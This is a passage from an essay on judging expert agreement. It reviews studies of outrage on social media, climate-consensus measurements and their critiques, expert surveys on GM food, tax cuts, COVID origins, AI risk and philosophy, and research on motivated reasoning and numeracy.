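Angry posts may also be shared more than calm ones. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the relationship did not appear consistently when *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) applied the same method to other collections of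 tweets.

Approval can teach people to express outrage more often. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. Two experiments with 240 people in a simulated network had similar results, which makes it less likely that the pattern on Twitter was a coincidence.

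Software also decides which posts people see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for several hundred users with those they would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. The data come from February 2023, and the company has since changed its system.

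Experiments on whether such feeds also make people more hostile have produced different results. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After ten days, people who had seen less hostility felt warmer towards the opposing party, and those who had seen more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. They found no significant effect on hostility between the parties, although switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right. The two results are compatible,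 since Piccardi and colleagues directly changed how much hostility people saw, while Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed.

Social media's effect on what people see matters more for judging a controversy than its effect on how they feel. The posts in a furious argument come from unusually hostile users. Other users may have rewarded those posts for their anger, and software may have pushed them to the top. Nearly any subject will produce some posts like that if enough people discuss it. The fury is therefore weak evidence of what most people think, and even weaker evidence of what critical thinkers think.

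### Disagreement without a row

Experts can also disagree for years without the public noticing. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed 3,367 people in early 2017 to compare climate science with the physics of cosmic rays, high-energy particles that reach the Earth from space. They chose cosmic rays because the field is relatively free of political and economic pressure. They asked everyone how much the experts disagreed, and the possible answers were "none" (0), "very little" (1), "some" (2) and "a great deal" (3). Different people received different versions of the questionnaire, of which there were two, so each group has two averages.

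| Group | Number of people | Field they rated | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic-ray physicists | 99 | Cosmic-ray physics | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Climate scientists | 457 | Climate science | 1.2 and 1.0 |
| Climate policy experts | 200 | Climate science | 1.4 and 1.5 |
| Dublin undergraduates | 697 | Climate science | 1.7 and 1.8 |
| Alumni of the University at Buffalo | 1,914 | Climate science | 1.6 and 1.6 |

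Climate scientists report less disagreement in their field than the physicists do in theirs, even though the public fights about climate science and the physicists' field is obscure. The physicists mostly attributed their disagreements to the subject itself. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the difficulty of getting the right data at 3.0 as a cause of disagreement and political ideology at only 0.9. Climate scientists rated these causes at 2.1 and 2.5. The physicists were also more willing to say that meeting an equally well-informed expert who disagreed sometimes made them less confident.

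The comparison has several weaknesses. The ratings measure perceived disagreement, and nobody checked them against what the scientists in each field believe. "Some" may mean different things to people in different fields. Only 99 physicists took part, although the worldwide community is only a few hundred people. Beebe and colleagues recruited the climate scientists through mailing lists for subjects such as ecology, coral reefs and ice. Of those who replied, 44% worked in biology and 23% in atmospheric science.

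Atmospheric scientists, whose work is nearest the core of the subject, reported more disagreement than ecologists did. Their average was close to 1.5, the middle of the scale, while the ecologists' average was well below it. Beebe and colleagues suggest that the two groups were thinking about different claims. A marine biologist might think of whether the planet is warming, which climate scientists do not dispute. An atmospheric physicist might think of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will cause, for which models produce different estimates. The survey asked about "climate change" in general, so its results can't separate the two.

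American climate experts also gave a lower average rating (1.0) than those from other countries (1.4). The Americans may have played down disagreements they knew about because they feared that opponents of climate policy would exploit any admission. They may also have had a more basic claim in mind, since people in the United States still argue about whether the planet is warming at all.

Beebe and colleagues expected American non-experts to report more disagreement among scientists than European non-experts would, because the public controversy is louder in the United States. The Americans reported slightly less. This counts a little against the idea that people infer expert disagreement from public controversy. But the comparison is a poor test of that idea, because the Americans were mostly older graduates of one university and the Europeans were mostly students at another.

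If disagreement like the physicists' can go unnoticed, the absence of a row is not much evidence of agreement. In the invented numbers for the beetles, 160 of the 200 claims that divide critical thinkers cause no row, as do 784 of the 800 on which they agree. Someone who hears nothing should lower their estimate of the chance of a split only from 20% to 17%. The figure for the charged claim is also 17%. Most questions that divide specialists never reach the public, because nobody outside the field has a reason to care about the answer.

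### Honest dissenters

Evidence that an industry has funded a campaign to cast doubt on a claim does not show that any particular dissenter is part of that campaign. Such evidence is easy to misuse, because people who know about the campaign may dismiss anyone who doubts the claim as a paid mouthpiece.

The 1998 oil industry plan gives a reason for caution. Its drafters wanted to recruit and train five scientists as "new faces" to join "recognized scientists who already are vocal", so they believed that some scientists were expressing doubts before the campaign began. The list of contributors is not conclusive either, since SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* notes a later dispute over whether one of the people named had been involved.

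Suppose that 100 scientists doubt a claim and an industry pays ten of them. If the industry gets those ten onto most of the talk shows, most of the doubters the public hears will be paid, even though 90 percent of all the doubters are independent. Airtime is therefore a bad guide to how many scientists have doubts, but a listener would still be wrong to assume that the next sceptical scientist they meet is paid by the industry.

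Being paid also doesn't make someone insincere or mistaken. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in the 1950s that a genetic trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. He was a consultant to the tobacco industry, and he was wrong. But he seems to have believed what he wrote, and other scientists had to answer his argument with evidence.

In Beebe and colleagues' survey, climate scientists agreed more strongly than cosmic-ray physicists (an average of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1) that when an expert rejects the dominant view, they usually wonder how well informed that person is. Their suspicion may be a sensible response to years of pundits posing as climate experts. It could also lead them to dismiss a competent critic too quickly, and the survey can't show how often that happens.

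Each side of a dispute can accuse the other of running a campaign. In 1972 the Tobacco Institute suggested that public health officials were knowingly misleading Americans about cigarettes. The 1998 plan accused supporters of the Kyoto treaty of "skillfully misrepresenting the science". Such accusations are easy to make, so they should carry little weight without documents like those from the tobacco companies' files.

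Even when it is well documented, a campaign is evidence about where a controversy came from. Suppose someone raised their estimate of the probability that critical thinkers are divided from 20% to 23% after hearing about a controversy. If they then learn that an industry paid for most of it, they should go back to about 20%, or perhaps slightly lower. They should not go to zero, because critical thinkers might be divided for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Finding out whether they are requires looking at what well-informed people think.

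## Finding out what well-informed people think

The direct way to learn whether well-informed people disagree about a claim is to ask them or read what they have written about it. Nobody keeps a list of critical thinkers, so researchers study specialists instead, who know the evidence even if some of them don't weigh it fairly. Researchers can read the statements of scientific bodies, count the published papers that support or reject the claim, or survey the specialists. Each method can go wrong, but a decent survey is far more reliable than a guess based on how angry people are.

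### How much a survey can tell

In the invented example of 1,000 politically charged claims, 520 caused public controversy, and critical thinkers were split over 120 of those. A reader who knew only that a claim was controversial would therefore put the chance of a split at 23%. Suppose specialists are then surveyed about all 520 claims. For each claim, the survey shows a large split with probability 0.9 if critical thinkers are split, and with probability 0.05 if they agree, perhaps because a question was confusing.

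The surveys will show a split on 108 of the 120 claims that actually divide critical thinkers, and on 20 of the other 400. A divided result therefore raises the chance that critical thinkers disagree about a claim to 108 out of 128, or 84%. The surveys will show near-unanimity on the remaining 12 divisive claims and on 380 of the others, so a near-unanimous result lowers the chance to 12 out of 392, or 3%.

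A divided survey result has a likelihood ratio of 18, compared with 1.2 for the public controversy, so the controversy hardly matters once a reader has a survey this good. Someone who had never heard of the controversy and started from 20% would end up at 82% if the survey showed division and 3% if it didn't. These figures depend on the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, and a survey that asks the wrong people or the wrong question has less favorable probabilities.

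### Statements by scientific bodies

Looking up an official statement takes a few minutes. The National Academies (2025), private institutions that advise the US government, reported that greenhouse gases from human activities are the main driver of the long-term warming. They called the evidence that these gases harm people's health and welfare "beyond scientific dispute". Their committee reviewed the published research and more than 200 outside comments. Seventeen academies elsewhere had taken the same view of the cause in a joint statement in 2001.

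The wording matters as much as it does in a poll. "Harm is beyond dispute" covers only the claim that there is some harm, not any particular estimate of how much.

A bigger problem is that someone has to choose the committee. The five people Chris Wright picked to write the Department of Energy's report also had scientific or economic credentials. One of them was Ross McKitrick, who had criticised the hockey stick graph. Yet according to Legal Planet's *The National Academies School the Trump Administration on Gold Standard Science* (2025), the two reports came to "dramatically different conclusions". Someone who read only one report would get a very different idea of what experts think from someone who read only the other.

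Some reasons for trusting the Academies more don't depend on one's view of the climate. They paid for the study from their own endowments, and the official who commissioned the other report had a policy to defend. But the Academies also wanted to influence a decision, since they did the study to inform the Environmental Protection Agency as it considered withdrawing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. A sceptic can also always say that the Academies filled the committee with people who already agreed.

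Official statements can also hide dissent within the organizations that issue them. Committee members bargain over wording until everyone can sign, and a society's leaders may speak for thousands of members without asking them. To find out whether this has happened, one has to look at what individual scientists write or say.

### Counting papers

Naomi Oreskes, who later studied ExxonMobil's advertisements with Supran, made that check in 2004 by reviewing the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change published between 1993 and 2003. None disputed that humans are affecting the climate. Three quarters accepted it, explicitly or implicitly, and the rest dealt with research methods or the ancient climate and took no position.

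Oreskes assumed that a paper about the effects of warming, or about ways to limit it, implicitly accepts that humans are causing it. Another team later retrieved almost the same set of papers and applied a stricter rule. They classed only 28% of 894 abstracts as endorsing human-caused warming and 72% as taking no position. This was a much smaller share of endorsements than Oreskes had found, but like her, they found no rejections.

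Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues produced the most famous number in the debate in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013). They searched a database for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and got 12,465 results. After they removed items that had no abstract, were not peer-reviewed or were not about the climate, 11,944 remained. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, then rated the abstracts without seeing the authors' names or the journals. At least two people were supposed to rate each abstract. They disagreed about its position a third of the time at first. After comparing notes, they still disagreed on 16%, and another person decided those.

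| What the abstract does | Number |
|---|---|
| States that humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| States that humans are causing warming, without saying how much | 922 |
| Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 |
| Takes no position | 7,930 |
| Calls the human role uncertain | 40 |
| Implies that humans have had little effect | 54 |
| States that humans have had little effect, without a figure | 15 |
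| States that humans have caused less than half of the warming | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 3,896 endorsements and the last three to 78 rejections. The 40 "uncertain" abstracts are an estimate, because Cook and colleagues re-read only 1,000 of the abstracts without a clear position, found five that called the matter uncertain, and scaled up. They then left out the 7,930 abstracts that took no position. The 3,896 endorsements are 97.1% of the remaining 4,014.

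Of the abstracts that took a position on human-caused warming, 97% endorsed it. This is not the share of scientists, or of all climate papers, that endorsed it. Two thirds of the abstracts took no position.

The level of agreement found in the 11,944 abstracts depends on which endorsements one counts and how one treats the two thirds of abstracts that take no position. Econlib, an economics website, published a critic's calculation that divides the 64 abstracts in the top row by the whole sample and gets 0.5%. Dividing all the endorsements by the whole sample gives 33%. Leaving out the abstracts that take no position gives 97%, and counting them as agreement gives about 99%.

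The 0.5% is the least informative of these figures, because it is calculated by counting papers that never mention the cause of warming, such as one about polar ice, as if they rejected the consensus. By the same method, fewer than 0.1% of abstracts put the human share of warming below half. But the critic is right that most of the endorsements say or imply only that humans are causing warming, which someone who thinks humans have caused a third of it could accept. Among abstracts that gave a figure for the human share, Skeptical Science counts 65 out of 75, or 87%, as making humans the main cause. (The table gives 64 out of 73, which is nearly the same.) That is a large majority, but the sample is very small.

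Cook and colleagues also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers, to find out whether papers with neutral abstracts took a position. Only 14% replied, but their replies covered 2,142 papers. The abstract raters had classed 62.5% of these papers as neutral or undecided, while the authors put only 35.5% in that group. More than half of the papers with neutral abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, according to their authors. The number of rejections also rose, from 12 to 39, so the abstracts had left out some dissent as well as a lot of agreement. Among the papers that their authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed the consensus.

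### Tol's objections

The best-known critique is by the economist Richard Tol. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, attacked nearly every stage of the work:

- **The sample.** Dropping the word "global" from "global climate change" gives 53,359 papers instead of about 13,000. Tol could not tell which way the narrower search had biased the result.
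- **The raters.** They were volunteers from one website who talked to each other. Twelve of them rated an average of 1,922 abstracts each, so they may have become tired, and Tol found signs that their ratings drifted.
- **Errors.** Tol estimated that 6.7% of the final ratings were wrong and that correcting them would lower the consensus to 91%.
- **Relevance.** Most of the papers were about the effects of climate change or policies to limit it. A tax expert who writes about carbon taxes has not tested what causes warming.

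Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) focused on the 91% in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*. When raters settled their disagreements, the number of endorsements fell by 6.7%, but the number of rejections fell by 29%, so the consensus rose from 96.6% to 97.1%. Tol had assumed that abstracts in every category would move in the same way. Because the neutral category was so large, this assumption turned 293 neutral abstracts into rejections, although the raters had originally found only 78 rejections. Only 1.8% of the disagreements about neutral abstracts had actually ended in a rejection.

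Cook and colleagues are right about this, and the 91% should be ignored. They also reran Tol's drift tests on the consensus percentage itself and found no drift. The variation Tol had detected came almost entirely from changes in how many abstracts were neutral.

Tol's point about relevance is better. In Tol's figures, the consensus is 93% or 94% among papers on methods and past climates, which are closer to the question of cause, and about 90% after a correction for misclassified papers. Tol described the overall result as climate researchers' "vote of confidence" in the smaller group who study causes. That seems fair. Confidence from neighbouring fields is some evidence, because people who study the effects of warming have reason to care whether its cause has been identified correctly, but it is weaker evidence than the judgment of people who study the cause themselves.

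Even by the lowest of those figures, nine out of ten papers that take a position endorse human-caused warming. Tol did not doubt this, and the same article says that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" the hypothesis that humans are causing climate change. A later critique, *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), objected that Cook's team had not tested for differences between raters, but added that clearing up such matters would establish the paper as "our best estimate of the consensus". The dispute was about how well researchers had measured the consensus, but a newspaper reader could easily have mistaken it for a dispute about the climate.

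In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021), Lynas, Houlton and Perry addressed the complaint about the search by including the plain term "climate change", which returned 88,125 papers from 2012 to 2020. They rated a random 3,000, discarded 282 that were not about climate science, and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718. The consensus is 99.85% if papers that took no position count as agreeing. Leaving those papers out, as Cook and colleagues did, gives 99.5%, with 845 papers endorsing human-caused warming and four rejecting it.

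Lynas and colleagues prefer to count papers that take no position as agreeing. Biologists seldom state in their papers that they accept evolution, and it would be odd for someone who doubted human-caused warming to publish study after study of its effects without mentioning those doubts. But the rule would be misleading on its own, since a literature that never mentioned a question would be counted as in perfect agreement about it. The rule distorts the result little in this case because nearly all the papers that do take a position agree that humans are causing warming.

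Lynas and colleagues also searched specifically for sceptical papers. They used a program that picked out words common in the sceptical papers of the earlier study, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and ranked all 88,125 papers by them. They read the abstracts of the top 1,000 and found 28 sceptical papers, 12 of them in the first 50. Together with those from the random sample, this made 31. The program probably missed some, but a large body of sceptical research would have been hard to overlook.

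Researchers can also measure how much scientists disagree without choosing a claim first. In *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature* (2021), Lamers, Boyack and colleagues searched about four million papers for sentences that cite other work and contain phrases such as "contrary to previous studies" or "no consensus". They found the most disagreement in the social sciences and the least in physics and mathematics. These results give a rough idea of how much disagreement is normal in a field. They don't distinguish arguments about basic claims from arguments about details, and most arguments in a healthy field are about details.

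### Surveying the scientists

Surveys avoid the problem of papers that state no position, because the researcher can ask the exact question that matters. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published the results of a two-minute questionnaire sent to 10,257 Earth scientists, mostly at American institutions. The 3,146 who replied included some well-known dissenters. The researchers asked them whether average temperatures had risen, fallen or stayed about the same since before 1800, and whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing them. On the first question, 90% said temperatures had risen, and on the second, 82% said yes.

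The answers varied a great deal by field. Only 47% of economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, said yes to the second question, compared with 64% of meteorologists. Among climate scientists with more than half of their recent papers on climate change, 75 of 77 (97.4%) said yes.

People often quote that last figure without mentioning that it comes from 77 specialists. If they were a random sample of a larger group of specialists, the true level of agreement could be anywhere from about 91% to nearly 100%. Choosing this group was still reasonable, because Doran and Zimmerman selected people by what they worked on rather than by what they had concluded, and so did not assume the answer.

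The wording was a more serious weakness, because someone who thinks that humans have caused a quarter of the warming could call that a significant contribution. Ten years later, in *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) asked a new sample of Earth scientists about the stronger claim that the Earth is getting warmer *mostly* because of human activity. Even so, agreement was higher, at 91% among everyone who answered the question and 98.7% among 153 people whom the researchers had independently confirmed as climate experts. All of those experts who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years agreed.

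Agreement had grown most among the groups that had earlier been doubtful. It had reached 84% among economic geologists and 91% among meteorologists, according to *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, a summary from Louisiana State University, where Myers and Doran worked. But the 2009 figure for meteorologists came from only 36 people, so the size of their change is uncertain.

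The response rate was 31% in the first survey and 25% in the second. If everyone who ignored the 2009 survey would have answered no to the second question, the true share answering yes would have been 25% instead of 82%. If they would all have answered yes, it would have been 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the gap shows how much the result depends on nonrespondents being similar to those who answered. The comparison with published papers helps because it doesn't depend on who answers a survey, and scientists can't easily have a career without publishing.

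Failing to control who can answer a survey is a worse problem than a low response rate. In 2003 Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch put a survey of climate scientists on the web behind a shared username and password. Critics alleged that somebody had sent both to a mailing list of climate sceptics, and there was no way to check who had filled it in. Bray and von Storch defended the results with statistical tests, but gave each person a separate link in later surveys.

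They also used a scale where others offered a yes or no, so their results are less clear-cut. Their survey of 2015 and 2016 asked scientists how convinced they were that most recent or near-future climate change is due to humans. About 48% chose 7, the highest point, 26% chose 6, and only 2% chose 1, meaning not at all. One campaigner could correctly report that most climate scientists are not fully convinced, and another that almost none of them reject the claim.

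Climate specialists do disagree about other things. In 2024, *The Guardian* asked scientists who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change how much warming they expected this century, and 380 replied. About 77% expected at least 2.5 °C, but only about half expected at least 3 °C. Those forecasts depend on what governments will do as well as on physics, so some of the spread may reflect disagreement about politics rather than the climate.

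### Pressure to conform

Agreement is less impressive if people are penalized for disagreeing. Tol argued that a paper on the effects of climate change is less likely to be published if it says that climate change isn't real or isn't caused by humans, and that people with such doubts are less likely to enter the field. Authors also tend to repeat the accepted view on matters outside their own study. All of this would make agreement look stronger in the literature than it is in people's actual beliefs.

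Anonymous surveys partly answer Tol's argument. Doran and Zimmerman kept names private, so their respondents had little to fear, and the level of agreement among the specialists was about the same as in published papers. This is evidence against the idea that many climate scientists privately disagree with what they publish. But no survey of climate scientists, however private, can test the other half of Tol's argument, because it would miss any doubters who never became climate scientists.

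Agreement rises with expertise, perhaps because people become convinced as they learn more, or perhaps because the unconvinced leave the field. The change among economic geologists is a little easier to attribute to evidence, since their careers don't depend on climate journals and some of them work closely with the fossil fuel industry. But this is a guess about motives, and the surveys did not follow individuals over time.

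In the earlier example, suppose conformity hides many real splits, so that a survey detects a split with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. Then 60 of the 120 claims that divide critical thinkers will look near-unanimous, along with the same 380 claims that don't divide them. The chance that critical thinkers are split despite a near-unanimous result rises from 3% to 14%. A divided result is still strong evidence of a split, with a 75% chance that the split is real. Pressure to agree is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of reported agreement than of reported disagreement.

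### The same check on other disputes

If this kind of check always found agreement, it would be useless. It doesn't, and the answers range from near-unanimity to deep division.

The dispute over **genetically modified food** looks much like the one over the climate. In Pew's 2014 survey, 88% of the scientists said it is generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults, which was the widest gap on any of the 13 questions. Most of those scientists were not specialists in food safety, but a National Academies committee that reviewed about 900 publications in 2016 also found no good evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Some 300 researchers did sign a statement in 2015 saying that there was no scientific consensus on the matter. We can't tell from the signatures what share of experts dissent, because nobody knows how many saw the statement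 and declined to sign.

How much economists agree about **tax cuts** depends on the specific claim. The University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of about 40 prominent economists at American universities. In November 2017 it asked whether the Republican tax bill then before Congress would make the American economy substantially larger within a decade. Of the 38 who answered, one agreed, more than a third were uncertain, and the rest disagreed. All but one agreed that the bill would substantially increase the national debt, and that one had misread the question. The panel had been similarly one-sided in 2012, when nobody agreed that a cut in income tax rates would pay for itself within five years. But many agreed that the same cut would raise output, and many others were unsure.

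Contention on the 2017 growth question was only about 0.06, but a third of the panel couldn't answer it, so the question wasn't settled for them. A low score can mean that experts agree, or that many of them don't know. The panel is also small, and its organisers choose its members. And voters can't learn from answers about growth or debt whether the people who gained from the bill deserved to.

Experts are more divided over **the origin of COVID-19**, although an early letter would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of their opinion. In February 2020, 27 scientists published the letter in *The Lancet*, condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. It did not mention that its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion.

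In 2024, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a better measure, a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries. On average they gave a 77% probability to natural spread from an animal and 21% to a research accident. These averages reflect both uncertainty among individual experts and disagreement between them. Most gave an accident at least some chance, and about a fifth thought it was the more likely explanation. Contention was therefore as high as 0.64, about the same as among Americans over the cause of global warming.

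Evidence since then has not ended the disagreement. A genetic study of swabs from the Wuhan market, published in September 2024, strengthened the case that infected animals had been on sale there. In January 2025 the CIA said that it now leaned towards a research-related origin, but with low confidence. In June a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared the data it had asked for. Well-informed people do disagree about this, though a clear majority of the scientists in the survey favoured one explanation.

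Another LessWrong exchange was about the risk that **artificial intelligence** could cause human extinction. One commenter thought that disagreement among experts needs no special explanation, because clever people often hold silly beliefs for silly reasons. The other replied that very good evidence should produce much more agreement, as it did on climate change, where the vast majority of experts had agreed within 15 years of an influential 1979 report. Experts on AI are divided. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. In a smaller survey of 111 experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence",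 the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. Many of them had therefore formed a view without knowing one of the main arguments. AI has also advanced a great deal since both surveys.

Philosophers disagree about nearly every question people think of as philosophical, and hardly anyone outside the subject gets angry about it. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers put 100 questions to philosophers, and 1,785 replied. 52% accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 32% towards the view that it isn't. 59% thought that free will is compatible with determinism, 19% thought that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, and 11% thought that we have no free will. There was more agreement about the external world. About 80% accepted that it exists and that we can know about it.

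Asking only the most specialised people does not always help in philosophy. About 67% of all respondents leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism, but in the earlier 2009 version of the survey, more than two thirds of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists. They may have been persuaded by arguments that other philosophers haven't studied, but it is at least as likely that people who already believe in God are more inclined to specialise in the subject.

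## Whether people on both sides have reasoned well

Able, well-read people defend both sides of many long controversies, but this doesn't show that both sides have reasoned well. Although such people seldom make elementary mistakes, someone who reasons well in general can reason badly about one subject. A physicist who would never rely on a single unrepeated measurement at work may rely on one in an argument about tax.

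People's ability is easier to measure than how well they used it on a particular question, so researchers have mostly asked whether the two sides of a dispute disagree less among people who know more or reason better.

### More science, wider gaps

If Americans disagree about climate change because many of them find the science hard, those who know more science should disagree less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on 1,540 adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012). Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10. They also answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 mathematical word problems. The researchers used questions about values to identify two opposed groups. "Hierarchical individualists" respect rank and dislike collective interference, while "egalitarian communitarians"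 favour equality and collective action.

The hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and the egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores in science and maths were slightly more worried (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly less worried (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people who scored best, and the same was true of nuclear power.

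Those correlations are tiny. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in worry that the scores account for, which is about 0.6% within one group and 1.4% within the other. Most of the gap already exists among people who know little science and, more strikingly, knowing more did not narrow it. The question was also about risk, which covers how much harm warming will do as well as what causes it, so some better-informed people may have accepted the cause and disputed the harm.

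Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics in a large national survey. They paired each of three measures of education (general schooling, science education and a science quiz) with each of two measures of identity (political conservatism and religious fundamentalism), which gave six tests per topic. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, 16 of the 24 tests showed a significantly wider gap among people with more education. None of the 12 tests on nanotechnology and genetically modified food did. People argue about modified food too, but American parties and churches have not taken sides over it in the same way.

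The climate result is the least reliable because only 141 people had answered all the necessary questions, while the pattern for evolution and the Big Bang comes from 2,058 people.

Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, or that education may make people more sure of themselves whether or not they know much about the topic. Other explanations are less damning. Educated people tend to follow politics more closely, so they know better which position goes with their party. And if one side is right, its better-informed members should be more confident than the rest, which would widen the gap even though they had reasoned well. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by surveying beliefs, so they need to test people on a problem with a known right answer.

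### An experiment with a right answer

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some people got a table about a cream for skin rashes, and others got one about city bans on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the cream or the ban sometimes worked and sometimes backfired. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) uses these numbers to illustrate the problem:

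| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of those without it, so the data support gun control. A hasty reader decides that gun control increases crime because 223 is much the largest number in the table, overlooking that there are more cities in the top row. The problem is hard, and 59% of the participants in the 2017 experiment chose the wrong answer.

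On the skin cream question, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics, and 75% of the most numerate tenth got it right. On the gun ban question, only 57% of that tenth did, because numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues think that people stop at the obvious but wrong answer if they like it and keep looking if they don't, and that the numerate people who keep looking then spot the mistake.

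The extra 20 points had a margin of error of 16, so the effect could have been anywhere from negligible to large. Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Defenders of the original finding replied that the failures might have come from small, unrepresentative samples.

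To meet that objection, Stagnaro and colleagues checked their choice of sample with one of the original researchers and registered their plan in advance. They gave the same numbers to a representative sample of 2,355 people, twice the size of the first, across five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it suited their politics, but numeracy helped equally whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This reverses the 2017 pattern, though the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

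The larger, preregistered study deserves more weight. It counts against the idea that clever people are especially biased, but it doesn't show that they are unbiased. Across the five topics combined, more numerate people made fewer mistakes but favoured their own side about as much as everyone else.

In a newer study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), participants judged two invented studies about the climate, and their attitudes influenced their conclusions. The more numerate participants treated the two studies more evenly, but the data were too weak to settle whether numeracy affects how strongly people favour the conclusion they already hold.

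### Ability, knowledge and fairness

A numeracy test can't pick out critical thinkers, because it doesn't measure what people know about a question or how fairly they weigh the evidence. A retired engineer might be excellent at maths and know a fair amount of atmospheric physics, but read papers about warming only to look for mistakes. His neighbour might be worse at maths and know less physics, but take equal care with reports she likes and dislikes. A single score for "sophistication" would rank the engineer higher, even though his neighbour treats the evidence more fairly. In their 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues combined science knowledge and numeracy into one scale for their main analysis, which was statistically reasonable but hid any difference between the two.

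Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, measured several qualities separately:

- **Knowledge of science**, from 12 questions about basic facts and nine about scientific method.
- **Reflection**, from problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.
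- **Openness to evidence**, from eight statements such as "People should always take into account evidence that goes against their opinions."

They also asked people how profound they found randomly generated nonsense. Two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, then gave their views on 17 scientific and pseudoscientific claims. The parties disagreed very little on most of the claims, although a separate group had expected all 17 to divide people by politics. Basic science knowledge predicted people's views most consistently, and better reasoners were generally closer to the scientific view. In two further experiments, Pennycook and colleagues told people to judge arguments about climate change in a partisan way. The better reasoners did not become more polarised, and may have become less polarised.

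In *Due deference to denialism* (2019), by contrast, the philosopher Neil Levy writes that political allegiance predicts which side people take in debates like the one over climate change, and that neither knowledge nor rationality does. His conclusion differs partly because of the topics he considers. Americans' views on global warming depend heavily on party, but their views on most scientific questions depend on it very little. Even Kahan and colleagues, who emphasise group loyalty, say that very few factual questions become signs of group membership. Those few include many of the disputes people have in mind when they call a question controversial.

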